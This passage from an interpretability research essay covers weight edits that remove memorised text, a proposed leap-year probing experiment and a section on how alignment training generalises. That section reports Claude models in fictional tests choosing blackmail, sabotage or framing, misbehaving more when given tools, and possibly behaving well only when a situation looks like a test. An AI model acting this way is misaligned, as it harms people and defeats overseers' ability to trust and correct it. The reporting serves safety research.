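Earlier studies had found that a memorised passage has high loss curvature when examined alone, because a slight change to the right weights makes the model forget it. But different passages depend on different weights, so averaging over many passages lowers the curvature associated with each one. If each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and 1 along a direction they all share, the average is 0.1 along each private direction and 1 along the shared one. Components for memorised passages therefore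 end up near the bottom of the ranking, as Merullo and colleagues found. In the bottom half of the components at one layer, activations were 23 per cent stronger for text the model could recite than for ordinary text. In the top tenth, they were 26 per cent stronger for ordinary text.

### What the model lost and what it kept

Merullo and colleagues deleted the low-curvature components from two matrices in each of three late layers. Before the edit, the model recited almost all of the selected training passages and famous quotations word for word. Afterwards, it recited 3.4 per cent of the passages and 16.1 per cent of the quotations. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

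| Kind of task | Performance after the edit, as a percentage of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93 to 99 |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74 to 86 |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66 to 74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3 to 16 |

The edit also made the model worse at predicting unrelated text. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The researchers chose the layers by checking which edits reduced recitation, so the table describes a targeted edit rather than a typical part of the model. A cruder method, which removes the smallest parts of a matrix without measuring curvature, left 17.5 per cent of the quotations intact, so the exact choice of components may not be critical.

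Among facts, rarity made a large difference. Accuracy changed by only a few points on the most common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78 per cent of its original value for a company and its chief executive. A study listed by Lee and colleagues had found no linear representation of that same relation, so two unrelated methods suggest that the model handles rare facts less systematically.

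Some of the arithmetic failures were very specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. This error fits a model that had memorised many small sums, but Merullo and colleagues point out that it also fits a precise mechanism such as Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles, which might occupy uncommon directions and break easily.

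Merullo and colleagues tested how an image classifier stores a rule and its exceptions, which Farné and colleagues' error rates could not show. They trained the classifier with random labels on a tenth of the images, so it could get those labels right only by memorising them. They then edited the network to remove the memorised labels. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6 per cent of these images and the true label for 10.5 per cent. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5 per cent and the true label for 66.5 per cent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network had stored many of its exceptions separately enough for the researchers to remove them, and it then mostly followed the general rule.

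A century-year rule might well use low-curvature components too, since few texts depend on it. An edit that made a model wrong about 1900 but not about 1904 would show that the two years rely on partly different weights. The edit might have removed a separately stored fact about 1900, or a seldom-used part of one general rule, such as a signal for "divisible by 100".

### How far alignment training spreads

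The same question matters for alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend. If the model has one representation of good conduct, training on some situations might improve its behaviour in all situations, but if it has many, the improvement might be limited to the situations covered by the training data.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the details behind Anthropic's finding that training on dilemmas like those in a test didn't reduce misbehaviour elsewhere. The test puts the model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of transcript:

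| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI's ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The advice transcripts resemble the test least, since the user has to make the decision and the AI takes no action. Yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered more than their topic. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19 per cent.

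Other results suggest that training had worked only in some contexts. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools, and the models misbehaved when they had tools and could act alone. Adding descriptions of tools to the training prompts reduced misbehaviour on the test faster, even though the tools were useless for the task. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, described their values differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think".

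By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team still considered this a problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training can have broader effects when it targets a well-defined failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The study didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

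### What the spread of behaviour can reveal

How far a change in behaviour spreads depends on the training data as well as on the model. Suppose the log odds that a model misbehaves in context $k$ are

$$m_k = \theta + \varphi_k$$

where $\theta$ is a parameter shared by all contexts and $\varphi_k$ affects only one. If a developer trains on $n$ such contexts equally, every context changes $\theta$, but only one changes each $\varphi_k$. Gradient descent therefore moves $\theta$ $n$ times as far as any $\varphi_k$. When the log odds in the trained contexts have fallen by $D$, those in a new context have fallen by

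$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,D$$

Suppose the model misbehaves half the time at first, and $D = 4$. Training reduces its rate of misbehaviour to 2 per cent in the trained contexts. In a new context, the rate falls to 12 per cent if the developer trained on one context and to 3 per cent if the developer trained on nine, even though the model has the same mixture of shared and separate parts in both cases. Such a model should generalise better from varied training data, as Kutasov and colleagues found, and poorly from near-copies of a single test.

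If training in one setting changes a model's behaviour in a very different one, the two settings must depend on some of the same parameters, so they cannot be completely separate inside the model. But what they share need not be a representation of right and wrong. After training on advice, one model in the blackmail scenario listed five options and weighed each before deciding to comply with its instructions. It may have acquired a better understanding of ethics, or a general habit of considering alternatives before acting.

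When a change fails to spread, the model may have separate representations of good conduct, or it may have one that it uses only when a situation looks like a safety test or when the AI in the story is called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work. A model's written reasoning may also become a less complete guide to how it solves problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more important to examine activations directly.

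## How to design a test that separates the three views

The experiments above examined different tasks in different models, so a finding about truth in Llama can't confirm or contradict one about addition in GPT-J. A better test would apply all the methods to one task in one model, with each view's predictions written down first. Leap years are a good choice because the rule is short and covers both common and rare cases. The design below is hypothetical, so it gives predictions but no results.

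The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* gives the official rule. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400. So 1600 and 2000 were leap years, but 1700, 1800 and 1900 were not.

### Why an average score hides the exceptions

Any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years. A model that only checked whether a year was divisible by 4 would count 100, so it would be wrong three times:

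| Rule the model might follow | Correct out of 400 years | Correct out of 4 century years |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 | 397 (99.25%) | 1 |
| Divisible by 4 and not a century year | 399 (99.75%) | 3 |
| No year is a leap year | 303 (75.75%) | 3 |
| The full rule | 400 (100%) | 4 |

A model can therefore score 99.25 per cent without having learned the century rule at all. Accuracy on century years can mislead too, because a model that always answered "no" would get three out of four right. A researcher should report results for leap and non-leap century years separately.

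### Exceptions in the calendar and exceptions in the model

The year 1900 is an exception to "divisible by 4" but not to the full rule. This makes it different from "went", which no rule for the past tense predicts. If $[n \mid y]$ is 1 when $n$ divides the year $y$ and 0 otherwise, the whole calendar fits in one line:

$$\text{leap}(y) = [4 \mid y] - [100 \mid y] + [400 \mid y]$$

This gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 for 1996, 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for 1900, and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for 2000. A model that represented the three signals along three directions could get every answer by adding them up.

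The model's answer has to change between 1896 and 1900, so a sudden change there may only reflect the calendar. To find exceptions that come from the model, a researcher should compare years that the full leap-year rule treats the same way. For example, 1900 and 2300 are both divisible by 100 but not by 400, but 1900 probably comes up much more often in the training text. If the model has stored a fact about 1900 and has no way to work out 2300, the split comes from the model rather than the calendar.

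### Choosing the model and the edge cases

Olmo 3 7B, a model from the research institute Ai2, would suit this test. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Ai2 released the model with its full training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training). More capable open-weight models exist, but we need the training data to count how often each year appears near the words "leap year".

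The prompt should name the Gregorian calendar, because century years before its introduction in 1582 were leap years in the Julian calendar. It should also ask for a one-word answer, since a model that could write out its reasoning might apply the rule there without having a general representation of it.

There are 84 century years from 1600 to 9900, in four groups of 21:

- the 1700 group, which includes 2100 and 2500
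- the 1800 group, which includes 2200 and 2600
- the 1900 group, which includes 2300 and 2700
- the 2000 group, which includes 1600 and 2400 and is the only one made up of leap years

Each century year needs a matching ordinary year with the same answer and the same last digit, such as 1890 for 1900 and 1980 for 2000. The researcher should fix the years, wordings, layers and cut-offs before looking at any activations, because with dozens of layers and several methods, some comparison will look striking by chance.

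The researcher should next confirm that the model gets the edge cases right. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* left GPT-2 out of its addition tests because the model got no sums right, so there was no successful mechanism to study. In this test, the model should answer correctly for both leap and non-leap century years, since always answering "no" would be right for 63 of the 84. If it is right only for 1900 and 2000, the researcher should stop, because that result would already suggest memorised facts and would leave too few cases for the remaining steps.

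### Training the probes

"Leap year" and "divisible by 4" give the same labels for non-century years, so a probe trained only on those years may score every century year as a leap year even if the model represents the full rule. Its AUROC among century years would then be about 0.5.

The researcher should therefore also train one probe on century years alone and a joint probe on both kinds of year. As with truth, a joint probe may succeed by adding up unrelated directions, so the important test is on a group of century years left out of its training. Some years from the 2000 group should also be left out, so that the test includes leap years for comparison.

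The test should leave out each non-leap group in turn. With the 1800 group left out, a probe could separate the 2000 group from the 1700 and 1900 groups by checking whether the first two digits form an even number. That shortcut fails on the 1800 group because 18 is even. Failure on the 1800 group alone would suggest that the probe had learned the shortcut, while failure on all three would be better evidence that the model handles the groups separately.

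### Moving activations between years

For interpolation, the researcher blends the activations of two years that have the same answer and records how far the model's confidence in that answer falls along the way. There are three kinds of pair to compare:

- an ordinary year and a century year, such as 1890 and 1900
- two ordinary years, such as 1870 and 1890
- two century years, such as 1900 and 2300

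The model answers "no" at both ends of each example, so the calendar doesn't require any change in between. Noise correction could still produce a dip on every path, so the results would be informative only if the three kinds of pair differ when compared at similar distances.

The cut-off for a large response should be relative to each pair. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried one cut-off for all directions but abandoned it because, on one measure, the most sensitive direction responded about 70 times as strongly as the least sensitive.

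For steering, the researcher fits a closed curve through the average activations of ordinary years that leave remainders of 0, 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 4. Moving along the curve from remainder 0 to remainder 1 should change the model's answer for 1996 from "yes" to "no". The researcher then adds the same movement to the activation for 2000. If the two years share a layout, that answer should also change to "no". This movement can't test 1900, because the answer is "no" before and after.

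A second curve goes through the averages of the four century groups. Moving along it from the 1900 group to the 2000 group should change the answer from "no" to "yes". Any four averages lie exactly on some closed curve, so we can test this one only on years left out of the fit.

The test uses straight paths as a comparison. If the four remainders are evenly spaced around a circle, a straight path between opposite remainders, such as 0 and 2, passes through the centre, where the activation carries no information about the remainder. If that path fails, the result would therefore be consistent with all three views.

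### Exchanging circuits

The researcher finds one circuit for ordinary years and one for each century group, then tests each circuit on the other kinds of year. A random sample of years won't work for this, because only 1 per cent of them are century years. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that the mix of prompts affects the circuit found. In one GPT-2 experiment, prompts about who received something were mixed with repeated sequences. When the recipient prompts made up 30 per cent of the mix, the resulting circuit was 88 per cent as faithful on that task as a circuit found on that task alone. At 40 per cent, the two were equally faithful.

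If the century-year circuits worked on ordinary years but the ordinary-year circuits failed on century years, a single rule could still explain the result, because century years require extra steps to check divisibility by 100 and 400. Swapping the "divisible by 100" signal between 1896 and 1900 would then be a more direct test.

### Repeating the tests across layers and training

Results can change from layer to layer, as they did for truth probes, so the researcher should run the probe, interpolation and steering tests at early, middle and late layers.

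Testing checkpoints can show whether a model starts getting century years right together or one at a time. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 21 checkpoints from the first stage of Olmo 3's training, from step 0 to step 1,413,814. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), later stages use different data and learning rates, so a change between stages might not come from longer training. A researcher who can train small models could also give century years their own tokens, as in the disjoint-vocabulary experiments, to see what little or no sharing looks like.

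### What each view predicts

The table gives a strong form of each view. Where two views make the same prediction, the cell says so.

| Test | One smooth representation | Separate fragments | Many smooth pieces | Results that would count against a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on century years | As accurate on obscure years as on famous ones | Accurate mainly on years the training text discusses | **Same as smooth** | Accuracy only on discussed years counts against smooth and many pieces. Accuracy on undiscussed years counts against fragments. |
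| Probe trained only on ordinary years | May work or fail on century years | Fails | **Same as fragments** | Success counts against fragments and many pieces. Failure counts against none. |
| Joint probe on a left-out century group | Works | Close to chance | **Same as smooth** | Failure on every left-out group counts against smooth and many pieces. Success counts against fragments. |
| Interpolation between years with the same answer | Similar dips for all three kinds of pair | Extra dips between century years as well as between ordinary and century years | Extra dips only between ordinary and century years | Extra dips of any kind count against smooth. None between century years counts against fragments. None between ordinary and century years counts against many pieces. |
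| Steering the 2000 group along the ordinary curve | Changes "yes" to "no" at normal strength | Little effect | **Same as fragments** | No effect even over short distances counts against smooth. A normal effect counts against the other two. |
| Steering left-out century years along the century curve | Works | Fails | **Same as smooth** | Failure counts against smooth and many pieces. Success counts against fragments. |
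| Circuit exchange | Works both ways, or only from century years to ordinary years | Fails both ways, even between century groups | Works between century groups but fails both ways with ordinary years | Two-way failure with ordinary years counts against smooth. Transfer between century groups counts against fragments. Transfer both ways with ordinary years counts against many pieces. |
| Training checkpoints | Century years become right together | They become right one at a time, the most discussed first | **Same as smooth** | Separate, frequency-ordered learning counts against smooth and many pieces. Simultaneous learning counts against fragments. |

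Only interpolation and circuit exchange can each separate all three views on their own. The two steering tests can do so together. Steering along both curves should work if there is one smooth representation, only along the century curve if there are many pieces, and along neither if there are fragments. Supporters of a view may dispute the prediction the table assigns to it, so all sides should agree on the table before anyone runs the tests.

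### Checking what the probes have learned

A flexible probe can memorise its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. They call this a control task, because a probe can learn it only by memorising words. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, they compared two kinds of probe:

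| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The probes were equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network could learn random labels almost as well, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

In the leap-year test, the control would give each year one random label, shared by all its wordings. If some wordings of 1900 are in the training data and others are in the test data, the control measures how well the probe can do by recognising 1900. If all of them are in one set or the other, nothing in the training data can predict the random label of an unseen year, so the probe will score at chance on the control. The main tests should split the data this second way.

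Splitting problems by difficulty level can easily put versions of the same question in both the pilot and test data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) at first split its maths problems this way, and most of the roughly 35 original questions behind the pilot data also appeared in the test data in another version.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that activations may contain the information needed to predict even random labels. Its probe, which prompted the model, scored 74.48 per cent on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels. If an activation clearly identifies a word, a probe can learn whatever label that word was given. Low selectivity might therefore mean only that the activation clearly identifies the year.

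A second control tests whether a probe is only detecting the final "00" of century years. The researcher would shuffle labels only among century years, so a probe that detected only the "00" would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles real labels only among activations from the same position, so that a probe gains nothing by detecting the position.

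### Untrained models and random directions

Probes can also succeed on an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a language model with random weights. A leap-year probe could also succeed on such a model, because even an untrained model gives different activations to different digits.

Comparing against shuffled labels doesn't rule this out. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained on physics equations, found that every smooth quantity it tested easily beat a shuffled version of itself. So it compared each trained network with untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations, and required the trained network's result to exceed the 95th percentile of theirs.

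Olmo 3's step 0 checkpoint is one untrained model, and the researcher can make more by drawing new random weights. With $B$ random models, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.17 for five models and 0.048 for 20.

Interpolation and steering need random directions for comparison. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space are too weak a baseline, because most of them point where real activations hardly vary. Each random direction should instead be the average of about 30 differences between the activations of randomly paired years, rescaled to the length of the real steering movement. These directions have the same pattern of variation (covariance) as real activations but no consistent connection with leap years.

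### Measuring the noise in circuit exchanges

A transferred circuit may score lower just because the test prompts happened to be difficult. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimates this noise by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing data with replacement:

1. Take a circuit and the 200 test prompts for its own variant of the task.
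2. Draw two new samples of 200 from those prompts and calculate the circuit's faithfulness on each.
3. Record the difference and repeat 2,000 times.
4. Use the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor, and count a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall is larger.

The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, with a range of 1.3 to 21.9. One further variant had a floor of about 122 points, so the researchers excluded the only pair that used it. For leap years, each sample should include every wording of each year it contains, because different wordings of the same year aren't independent. Repeating the circuit search would also show how much of the difference comes from the search itself.

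### How many century years are enough

If a probe is right on a share $p$ of $N$ independent cases, the usual 95 per cent error bar is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

This formula fails on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that a perfect score gives an error bar of zero, however few cases the test has. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. After a perfect score on $N$ cases, the Wilson interval runs from $N/(N+1.96^2)$ to 1. A model that gets all four century years in a 400-year test right could have a true accuracy as low as 51 per cent. If it gets all 21 years in one century group right, the lower limit rises to 85 per cent.

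The usual formula is still good enough for planning. For an error bar of 10 percentage points, in the worst case of $p = 0.5$,

$$N = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 97$$

A random sample would need about 9,700 years to include 97 century years, so the researcher should select them deliberately.

Extra wordings of the same years add little. If each year appears in $m$ wordings whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of prompts has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

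$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Qiu estimated $\rho$ at about 0.74 for maths problems made by varying a template. In those data, the standard deviation of the average score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

With the same $\rho$ and ten wordings per year, the design effect is 7.66, so the test would need $97 \times 7.66$, or about 743 prompts. That requires 75 century years. Even with unlimited wordings per year, the test would need 72 century years. The true $\rho$ for leap years could be quite different, so the researcher should estimate it in a pilot study with separate years.

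The 84 century years from 1600 to 9900 barely meet this requirement, and the accuracy check will probably remove some. The range from 10,000 to 99,900 adds another 900, of which 225 are leap years. The model may split five-digit numbers into tokens differently, so the researcher should analyse these years separately before combining them with the others.
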